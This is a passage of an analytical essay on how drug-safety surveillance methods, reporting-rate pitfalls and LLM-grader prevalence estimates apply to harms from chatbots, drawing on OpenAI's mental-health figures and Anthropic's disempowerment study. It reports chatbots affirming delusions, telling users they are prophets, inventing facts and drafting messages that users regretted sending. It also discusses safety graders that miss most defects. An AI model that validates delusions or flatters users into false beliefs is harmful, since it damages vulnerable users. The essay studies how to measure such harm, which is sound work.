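*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later used capture–recapture to estimate how complete the VAERS reports were. It compared them with cases from two studies, covering 19 states from December 1998 to June 1999. The sources contained 84 cases between them, and VAERS had received an estimated 47% of all cases, a far higher share than in the median drug study. But 47% of at least 84 cases is at least 39 reports, and in early July VAERS had only 15 from the whole country. Most of the reports must have arrived after the news broke. Before then, VAERS had probably received reports of fewer than one case in five. The probability that one of these same cases had been reported therefore more than doubled within months.

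Reporting rates may also change with a drug's time on the market. The "Weber effect" is a supposed peak in reports around the end of a drug's second year on sale, followed by a decline even if people use the drug as much as before. It is named after Weber, who wrote a British analysis of anti-inflammatory drugs in the 1980s. Later analyses of American reports did not find the pattern for most newer drugs, so it is not a dependable correction. Some evidence still supports the underlying idea that doctors pay more attention to new products. Rey and colleagues cite French research in which doctors reported serious reactions more often than mild ones, especially once a drug had been on the market for a few years, presumably because they stop reporting mild reactions they have seen before.

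If something similar happens with chatbots, complaints about a new model would fall after a few months as users got used to its faults, and the company could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug-safety analysts often don't know how many people took a drug, or what share of reactions led to a report. They can still look for signals by comparing the mix of reports for each drug. If 10% of the reports about one drug concern liver damage, and only 2% of the reports about other drugs do, the first drug deserves a closer look. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio.

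Here is an invented example with chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| Other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The ratio is

[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

which here is 40/400 divided by 60/3,000, or 10% divided by 2%. The answer is 5. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2, with three or more reports and a statistical test to rule out chance, as a signal.

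The attraction of this method is that the denominator cancels out. Reports are again the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting probability. Write E for the use of chatbot A, h for its rate of delusions and p for the chance that someone reports one. Write g and q for the rate and reporting probability of everything else that people complain about. Then a = E × h × p and b = E × g × q, so

a / (a + b) = hp / (hp + gq)

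and E has disappeared. If chatbot A's users are simply keener to complain about everything, p and q rise by the same factor and that cancels as well.

The method's weaknesses come from the terms that remain in the formula. The share of delusion reports depends on g and q, which have nothing to do with delusions. Suppose chatbot A's company makes an invoicing mistake and 1,600 customers complain. Delusions now account for 40 of 2,000 reports, or 2%. The ratio falls from 5 to 1 and the signal disappears, though chatbot A is causing as many delusions as before. Drug-safety analysts call this masking. The obvious remedy is to leave out billing complaints for every chatbot, but somebody then has to decide which complaints are irrelevant, and should do so before seeing how each choice affects the ratio.

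Publicity can also raise the ratio. If a newspaper story about chatbot A and delusions leads twice as many of its affected users to report them, the 40 reports become 80 out of 440, and the ratio rises to about 9, again without any change in harm.

A ratio of 5 also does not mean that chatbot A is five times as dangerous. Suppose it has 20 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million combined. Chatbot A would then have 2 delusion reports per million users, and the others would have 6. Its ratio is high only because its users report so few other problems. The method also compares chatbots only with one another, so if all of them encouraged delusions equally, every ratio would be about 1.

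People misuse the method and the reports behind it despite repeated warnings. FDA states in the notes to its data files that the data cannot be used to calculate incidence or compare drugs. Yet *Inflammasome Targeted Therapy in Pregnancy* describes its analysis of FAERS as a way to "appropriately estimate the incidence" of problems in pregnancy and in newborns. Incidence cannot be calculated from FAERS because the database does not record how many pregnant women took the drugs.

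Other papers seem to offer more evidence than they have. *Adapalene‐Associated Cutaneous Adverse Events* used four measures of disproportionality to examine skin problems in reports about adapalene, an acne treatment. All four are calculated from the same counts of reports, so agreement between them can show that a result does not depend on the choice of formula, but it does not amount to four pieces of evidence that the drug causes the problem. Because adapalene is applied to the skin, it is also unsurprising that most of the reported problems are skin problems.

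Lawsuits can also affect which harms get reported. *The Association between Ranitidine Use and Gastrointestinal Cancers* used FAERS to study a heartburn drug, and lists lawyers among the people who send in reports. Many people sued ranitidine's makers after FDA had the drug taken off the market in 2020 over a possible carcinogen. In such a case, a high ratio for cancer might partly reflect what law firms were looking for. Reports can influence lawsuits too. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the AEMS dashboard gives plaintiffs' expert witnesses a new source of figures. Reports of harm from chatbots and lawsuits against chatbot companies will probably affect each other in the same way.

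The ratio is still useful for choosing, with little effort, which of thousands of combinations of product and harm to investigate first. It is a misuse to publish the ratio as the result of that investigation.

### Getting the denominator from health records

To turn a signal into a rate, regulators need records that show, for the same group of people, who used the product and who was harmed. Health insurers and hospital groups often have such records. Searching them for harms, rather than waiting for reports, is a form of active surveillance.

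RotaShield is a good example because the early evidence was weak. Trials before the vaccine's approval found 5 cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 others, a difference that could have been chance. By July 1999, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, VAERS had received 15 reports, about as many as one would expect in the week after vaccination even if the vaccine didn't cause the condition. But CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, which looked suspicious.

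CDC therefore turned to Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in northern California whose records showed which infants had received the vaccine. The rate of intussusception was 45 per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant followed for a year) among the unvaccinated and 314 in the week after vaccination. These rates came from nine cases, only three of them in vaccinated children. After adjustment for age, the risk in that week was 5.7 times as high as among the unvaccinated, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the data were compatible with no effect.

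CDC told doctors to postpone using RotaShield anyway. It expected better data within a few months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a delay would do little harm. The larger studies then confirmed the link. One followed 463,277 children in ten managed-care organisations, of whom 56,253 had received RotaShield, and found that intussusception was 30 times as likely three to seven days after the first dose. Another compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not, and found it was 37 times as likely in that period. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

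The studies put the extra risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants, or roughly 1 case per 10,000 doses. In July there were 15 reports and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so dividing reports by doses would have given 1 in 100,000, about a tenth of the measured risk. With the 112 reports that had come in by December, the same division gives about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured risk. But that is partly luck, since the reports included some infants who would have fallen ill anyway and left out many whom the vaccine had harmed. The denominator was reasonably good both times, so the difference between the two estimates came from the numerator.

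The United States now has standing systems for this kind of work. The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects CDC with several health-care organisations. For a newer rotavirus vaccine, *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* used the Datalink and found 6 cases in the week after vaccination across 207,955 doses, or about 1 per 35,000 doses. FDA has a similar programme called Sentinel, which began as a pilot, Mini-Sentinel. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2014), in *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, searched records from three health plans in the pilot for billing codes that suggested intussusception. They then read the medical records to confirm the diagnosis and the vaccination, because codes alone would have introduced errors into both the numerator and the denominator of the rate.

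Active surveillance is weaker than spontaneous reporting in one respect, because someone has to decide what to look for. A health plan can count bowel obstructions after vaccination once it knows they are a concern. The RotaShield trials had raised that concern, but the first clue to a wholly unexpected harm may well be a doctor's report.

### Using the same approach for AI

Several researchers want a similar reporting system for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied systems for drugs, vaccines, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend that the law require AI developers to report a short, clearly defined list of severe events, while users and other companies can report lesser harms voluntarily. They warn that a broad duty to report could overwhelm the agency with trivial cases. Where a suitable system already exists, they would use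 it, so AI failures in medical devices would be reported to the FDA.

This seems right as a way to discover harms that nobody predicted. Gailmard and colleagues also suggest that the reports could show that certain harms are less common than people expected, but sixty years of drug reports give little support for that. A low count may only mean that people aren't reporting, which happened at the French hospital even though the law required them to report.

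The purpose of a reporting system affects how much people report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between reports meant for learning and reports meant for holding someone responsible. It notes that systems rarely do both well, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. In aviation, NASA runs a separate scheme for learning, which protects pilots who report from some penalties, including licence suspension. An AI company that expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit has a similar reason to report little.

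The harm from RotaShield was also easier to detect than most AI harms will be. CDC attributes the successful detection to the event being unusual, fairly frequent, and soon after vaccination. It contrasts this with paralysis from the old oral polio vaccine, which occurred about once in a million doses, and with conditions that develop slowly. A burn from following a chatbot's cleaning advice is like the RotaShield case, while depression that deepens over months of conversations is more like the slowly developing conditions.

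A vaccine also stays the same from one month to the next. The infants in New York and Kansas received the same product, so doctors could add their cases together. A company can change a chatbot's model or hidden instructions overnight without changing its name. Forty complaints about "the chatbot" might then concern four different systems, and the one that caused the harm may be gone before anyone notices a pattern. RotaShield had been on sale for more than ten months when CDC suspended it. A report about AI would have to record the exact version of the model to be of much use, as a drug report records the dose. The company can supply that information, which users usually can't.

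Drug safety also depends heavily on doctors. A doctor knows what the patient is taking, sees other patients on the same drug, and can order tests. For example, X-rays or similar images confirmed the diagnosis in all 15 of the first RotaShield reports. People don't need a prescription to use a chatbot, and no professional monitors the effects on them. A psychiatrist who treats someone for delusions might be the best person to spot a connection, but only if they think to ask about chatbots. Adding that question to hospital admission forms would take little effort, and would give researchers a source of cases that does not depend on users recognising the problem.

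Drugs and chatbots differ most in who has the records. A drug company does not know who took its pills. Insurers and hospitals, which are independent of the company, know who received a prescription and who fell ill afterwards. An AI company normally has a log of every message its chatbot sent, which is a far better record of exposure than any prescription database. It can look up the conversation behind a complaint and check whether the chatbot said what the user claims. But the log seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards, and outsiders can't search it without the company's permission. An equivalent of Sentinel for injuries would have to link chat logs with medical records, which would be very hard to do without violating people's privacy. Counting bad replies requires only the log, so a company can do it without waiting for complaints.

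## Measuring harmful conversations by sampling and classifying traffic

A company that keeps its chatbot's conversations can estimate how often something goes wrong without waiting for complaints. It defines a category, such as conversations in which the user talks about suicide, then randomly samples conversations and measures what share of the sample fits the category. Multiplying that share by the total number of conversations gives an estimated number of cases.

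Most of these categories are rare. If one conversation in 2,000 qualifies, a sample of 500 will probably contain none. A sample of a million will contain about 500, but someone has to find them among the rest. Companies therefore leave most of the reading to a classifier, now usually a language model with written instructions, which researchers call a grader or judge. People label a much smaller set of conversations to find out how often the grader is wrong. The resulting estimate depends on the grader's error rates, which the company can measure, rather than on the unknown probability that someone reports a harm.

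### Drawing the sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest samples its content and classifies it with an LLM grader every day. Experts write the policy and label a reference set, and the company uses a grader only if its labels come close enough to the human ones. People then keep checking a random sample of its output. The grader costs less than a tenth as much as human review and finishes within a day. The resulting figures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so relying on reports would have given the company a rather different picture of its site.

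Pinterest also designs its sampling to find more of the rare cases. An older safety model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. Analysts then correct for this oversampling by giving those items less weight.

In an invented example, a company has a million conversations, of which 10,000 look risky. It samples a tenth of the risky-looking ones (1,000) and a thousandth of the others (990). The grader finds 40 bad conversations in the first group and 1 in the second. Each of the 40 stands for 10 conversations and the single one stands for 1,000, so the estimate is 1,400 bad conversations, or 0.14%. A plain random sample of the same size would have contained about three bad conversations instead of 41. At Pinterest, the weighting raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The estimate in the example depends heavily on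 one conversation, which accounts for 1,000 of the 1,400. If the grader had found no bad conversations in the second group, the estimate would have been 400.

A sample represents only the traffic the company draws it from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and every conversation with a file attached. People may well use temporary chats for their most embarrassing conversations. Some users also upload abuse images to ChatGPT, and a sample without attachments would miss most of that misuse.

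### OpenAI's measurement of users in distress

For its October 2025 figures on mental health, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what counts as a sensitive conversation and what a good or bad reply looks like. The mental-health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania as well as milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. Another is meant to separate healthy use of the chatbot from exclusive attachment to it at the expense of relationships or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then estimated how much of its traffic met them.

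OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively.

These head counts are less certain than they look. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that a small change in method can shift the figures considerably, and that its estimates might change materially as it revised its taxonomies. Part of the reason, according to a footnote, is that OpenAI has to accept flagging some harmless conversations (lower precision) to catch a useful share of the real cases (recall). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where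 even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a test for a disease is right 99% of the time, for both ill and healthy people, and 100 people in a million are ill. The test flags 99 of the 100 ill people. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags has the disease.

OpenAI published one figure for agreement between experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. The figure matters for OpenAI's claim that bad replies fell by 65%, since experts who disagree about what a bad reply is will also disagree about how many remain. It does not measure whether OpenAI identified the right users as distressed. Experts might agree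 more easily that someone is planning suicide than on the best reply to them, but they might find it very hard to recognise mania from a few typed messages.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, uses language-model graders to score replies to deliberately difficult prompts, but gives no error rates for the classifiers behind the 0.07% and 0.15%. Platformer hoped for updated prevalence figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, gives more test results but no new prevalence figures or classifier error rates. It does explain that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. Recall may therefore be a problem, because a classifier that looks at only one message or one conversation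 will miss such cases.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is therefore a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

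Solving this for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model graders.

The table applies it to OpenAI's 0.07%, treating that figure as the flagged share and assuming a recall of 80%.

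| Specificity | True prevalence | Real cases among flagged users | Real cases among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0875% | 100% | 700,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 86% | 600,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 29% | 200,000 |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unaffected users gives a result close to the published one. If it wrongly flags 7 in 10,000, false alarms account for the whole 0.07%. At any higher false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one of the inputs is wrong.

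The bottom row is surely wrong, because some of 800 million people will be psychotic or manic in any given week. But 200,000 and 600,000 are both believable, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer. OpenAI hasn't published the recall or specificity of these classifiers, or said whether 0.07% is the raw flagged share or a corrected figure.

Recall matters much less than specificity, because missed cases come from a small group and false alarms come from the more than 99.9% of users who are fine. At a specificity of 99.99%, raising the assumed recall from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated true prevalence only from 0.10% to 0.067%. Dobi and colleagues give a similar example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of what it flags is harmless. They therefore write Pinterest's instructions to the grader mainly to avoid false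 alarms, and they treat a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect until experts have checked the flagged items. Pinterest normally publishes its internal figures without the correction, and applies it when the false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction is less drastic for more common categories. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable, and found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers had found lowered the figure to 22.9% (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 26.7%).

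A grader can also miss most of what it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions for real customers, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a grader flags one case in ten, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its specificity. In one setting it flagged nothing although defects were present, so a reported rate of zero from a grader this weak is no evidence that the true rate is low.

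The range of 29% to 56% is only an illustration, because it combines a recall for kinds of defect with a flagged share for individual turns of conversation. The correction needs error rates and prevalence measured for the same unit. The unit matters for figures about users because false alarms add up over a week. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 100,000, and a company counts a user as distressed after a single flag. If a typical user sends 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, about 5 in 10,000 unaffected users get a flag. Correcting for that would reduce the table's figure from 560,000 people to 200,000.

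### Measuring the error rates

People have to label conversations to calculate a classifier's recall and specificity, and rare categories require a great many labels. To be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.99%, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 harmless conversations and find none that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

It is much cheaper to review only the flagged conversations, which gives the precision. The true prevalence is then

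true prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

If reviewers read a few hundred flagged cases and found that half were real, a flagged share of 0.07% and a recall of 80% would imply a true prevalence of about 0.044%. OpenAI could publish such a precision figure without revealing anything about individual users. Recall would remain hard to measure, because the missed cases are scattered among millions of unflagged conversations. Pinterest's weighted sampling would help here too, because reviewers would read more of the unflagged conversations that look risky.

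*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes uncertainty in recall and specificity as well as sampling error. In one of its examples, a grader with 90% recall and 70% specificity flags 30% of cases, and it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of about that width might be good enough for a test score, but it would be useless for a condition that affects 0.07% of users. The paper's formula also implies that, for a rare condition, nearly all the uncertainty from human labelling comes from specificity, so a company should use most of its labels on harmless conversations.

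The interval becomes very wide when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, recall + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a grader that does little better than guessing. With a recall of 20% and a specificity of 85%, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated rate by 20 points.

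Researchers differ somewhat on which conversations people should label. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled set contains a larger share of bad cases than real traffic does, which some rival methods cannot handle. A company can then collect bad cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. But the grader has to make mistakes at the same rate in both sets, and it may not. A classifier for suicidal intent will rarely misclassify a request for a recipe, but it could easily misclassify messages from a novelist, a nursing student or a grieving friend. A labelled set full of such messages will make the specificity look worse than it is across all traffic, and a set with none will make it look better. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the conversations for human checks from the same random sample as the estimate. This seems safer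 for rare harms, because a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point matters so much.

The grader's error rates can also differ between models. A company that measures them on an old model's replies and applies them to a new model is assuming that the grader judges both equally well, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats this as an assumption that needs justification. A new model might phrase its bad replies more gently, so that the grader misses more of them and the model appears to have improved. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calculates how large the errors can be before the direction of a comparison becomes uncertain. If each underlying rate could be off by 5 percentage points, then of three measured differences of about 2, 7 and 17 points, only the 17-point difference is certain to be in the right direction.

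All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Dobi and colleagues compare their grader with the majority vote of three reviewers, and note that even a majority of three differs measurably from a single reviewer. When experts disagree about what counts as mania, the correction can at best estimate what a company's own reviewers would have concluded if they had read every conversation.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

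Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published much more about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really theirs, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could have such an effect.

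Researchers sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
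|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Anthropic found mild cases of each type in one in every 50 to 70 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

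The rate of severe reality distortion, 0.076%, is very close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but the two rates measure different things. OpenAI counted users by their apparent state of mind, regardless of how well ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations, and considered both what Claude said and how the user responded. Anthropic would not count a conversation in which Claude replied sensibly to a user with psychosis, but could count one in which Claude invented facts while talking to a user without any illness.

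To check Opus, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of those ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. This is more validation than OpenAI has published, but it is not enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,300. That rate, 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those Opus rated. If Opus wrongly called 1% of them severe, errors could account for the whole figure. The check can't rule that out, because it covered only 50 conversations, which the researchers chose to include many severe cases.

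Agreement within one level is also too lenient a test. If Opus rates a moderate case as severe, that still counts as agreement, but the mistake raises the published rate. The difference between the two levels can be small. Under the grading instructions, it is moderate for an AI to agree once that a neighbour could be spying through a smart TV, but severe for it to spend 40 messages supporting a user's belief that their husband is poisoning them. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If a tenth of the moderate cases had been wrongly rated severe, they would have added about 0.04 percentage points, more than half of the published rate.

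Some of the severe cases are real. The study's summaries describe long conversations in which Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to claims of surveillance by intelligence agencies, or told users that they really were prophets. But the summaries also come from a language model, because the researchers protected users' privacy by not reading the conversations.

The initial filter, by contrast, makes the measured rate too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that the full process would have rated moderate or severe for potential. If it discarded conversations with severe reality distortion at the same rate, the 0.076% should be about 0.086%. But the test used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Haiku discarded 78% of those, compared with 93% of ordinary traffic, so the 12% figure may not hold for ordinary traffic.

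The study's confidence intervals do not account for any of these errors. The interval for signs of actual reality distortion is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it reflects only random sampling error. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

### Potential and actual harm

For conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Signs of reality distortion could be remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", or actions based on a false belief. Some users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. With action distortion, users typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it.

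About a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion contained such signs, as did about 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. The researchers regard these figures as a probable lower bound because they saw each conversation in isolation. They would miss, for example, a user who sent a disastrous message and never mentioned it again.

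That is reasonable if the classifier has few false positives, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with their judgment on a handful of real examples. They argue that if it were prone to false positives, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. Anthropic describes the results as reasonable evidence, but not confirmation, that people acted on what Claude told them. Even so, a user's report that a message damaged a relationship comes much closer to showing a harmful outcome than anything in OpenAI's figures.

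Anthropic also ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types of distortion. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a larger share of thumbs-up than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

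People who rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message. The result still fits complaints from families of people with delusions, in which relatives often saw the problem when the user did not. Reality distortion is less common among thumbs-down ratings, so a company that looked for it there would be less likely to find it.

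## Choosing between tokens, messages, sessions, users and tasks

Even with a perfect classifier, a company would have to choose what to divide by. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies in one week, each to a different person. It has a million users, who hold 5 million conversations and send 25 million messages. The rate is 1 in 10,000 users, 1 in 50,000 conversations or 1 in 250,000 messages. Each rate measures something different, and the three can move in opposite directions from one year to the next.

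### Tokens and messages

Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. A rate per token might help someone plan how much text a monitoring system must process, but it has little to do with anyone's risk. It also tends to fall because newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Panto, a software vendor that collects statistics about OpenAI, relays figures for one year in which weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise rose about eightfold and reasoning tokens per organisation rose about 320-fold. If both figures cover the same customers, and the number of customers did not shrink, reasoning tokens per message rose at least 40-fold. Harm per reasoning token would then fall at least 40-fold even if harm per message stayed the same.

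A rate per message measures how often a single exchange goes wrong, which helps the people who train the model. But it favours a company whose customers send a lot of trivial messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the extra messages are about recipes and the number of harmful exchanges stays the same, harm per message falls by a third.

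Changes in subject can instead raise the rate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found far more potential for harm in conversations about relationships than in those about software. If ChatGPT's traffic is shifting toward personal subjects like relationships, its rate of harm per message could rise even if the model handles every subject as well as before.

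### Conversations and sessions

Conversations match the way many harms develop more closely than single messages do, since a delusion or a suicidal plan may build up over many messages. But a conversation with several thousand messages counts the same as a single request to convert ounces into grams.

Averages also hide long conversations. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI also said that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours straight. If 2% of teenagers did this every day, they would account for about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. Long conversations may also be riskier per message. OpenAI built a separate test from long conversations that it expected to go wrong, which it would have had less reason to do if a model's early replies were a good guide to its later ones. It reported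 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on this test.

The company also decides where one conversation ends and the next begins. Someone who discusses the same fear every evening for a week produces seven conversations by opening a new chat each time, but only one by returning to the same chat. An app that started a new chat after every hour's break would have more conversations, and so a lower rate, without any change in what the model wrote. Analysts can avoid this by grouping messages into sessions with a fixed rule, such as starting a new session after 30 minutes of silence. That makes products easier to compare, but it splits a months-long relationship with a chatbot into hundreds of sessions, most of which will look harmless.

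### Weekly users and OpenAI's two sets of figures

A rate per user comes closest to what a worried parent or a health official wants to know, which is how likely a person is to be affected. For its October 2025 estimates of users in distress, OpenAI gave both a share of weekly users and a share of messages. With a weekly message total, one can work out how many flagged messages there were for each flagged user. National Review quotes Chatterji and colleagues' figure for July 2025, which is 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. OpenAI's new economic analysis (2025) gives more than 2.5 billion messages a day for the same month, which is consistent with that. Then

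flagged messages per flagged user = messages per user × share of messages ÷ share of users

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users | Messages | Messages per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 | 1.8 million | 3.7 |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.05 million | 9 million | 8.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.05 million | 5.4 million | 5.1 |

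The last column is approximate, partly because it combines July's traffic with October's percentages and partly because those percentages are rounded. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the 3.7 for psychosis or mania could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 5.9.

The figure for suicide has a further problem, because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. It counted users whose conversations included "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", but messages with the broader "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent". Someone who hints once that their family would be better off without them could add to the message count without being among the 0.15% of users. The 8.6 is therefore a maximum for the users OpenAI counted. If half of the flagged messages came from other people, the average would be 4.3. For the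 other two conditions, OpenAI used the same wording for users and messages.

Counting by user or by message affects how serious a problem looks. The same share of users is flagged for suicide as for emotional reliance, but five messages are flagged for suicide for every three flagged for reliance. A company that wanted a small number for psychosis or mania could truthfully quote 1 message in 10,000 instead of about 1 user in 1,400.

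OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one condition, so adding up the three categories would count those users more than once. The share of weekly users showing signs of at least one condition is between 0.15%, if the categories overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they do not overlap.

The news site Decrypt confused the two columns. It multiplied ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users by 0.05%, the share of messages, and reported nearly 400,000 people. The share of users gives 1.2 million, three times as many. Decrypt's calculation would work if every user sent one message a week, but the average user sends about 26. Someone with a few flagged messages among many ordinary ones counts as an affected user but barely raises the share of flagged messages.

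The rate of harm per user can also change when the model's safety doesn't. Someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every night, so an increase in casual users lowers the rate. If existing users send more messages, the rate can rise even though each message is as safe as before. The rate also depends on whom the company counts. OpenAI's usage data leave out people under 18, and its comparison of new and established users leaves out banned accounts. Dividing harms to minors by those totals would leave the victims out of the denominator.

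### Why weekly figures do not add up to a year

If 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the total over 52 weeks is 62.4 million user-weeks. The number of people affected could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same users showed signs every week, to 62.4 million, if each user showed signs in only one week. Calculating it requires dividing the user-weeks by the average number of weeks in which each affected person shows signs, and OpenAI has not published that average.

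Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had 12 million chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025. They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% of users to the estimated number of American chatbot users, then added up the weeks. They warn that one person may have several such conversations, and that they may have counted a conversation more than once if it lasted longer than a week. They estimated that there were about 243 million weekly users by December 2025, and 0.15% of that is about 365,000, so the 12 million conversations could have come from as few as 365,000 people. Repeat counting has less effect on the estimated threefold growth since 2024, provided that crises did not become longer or shorter.

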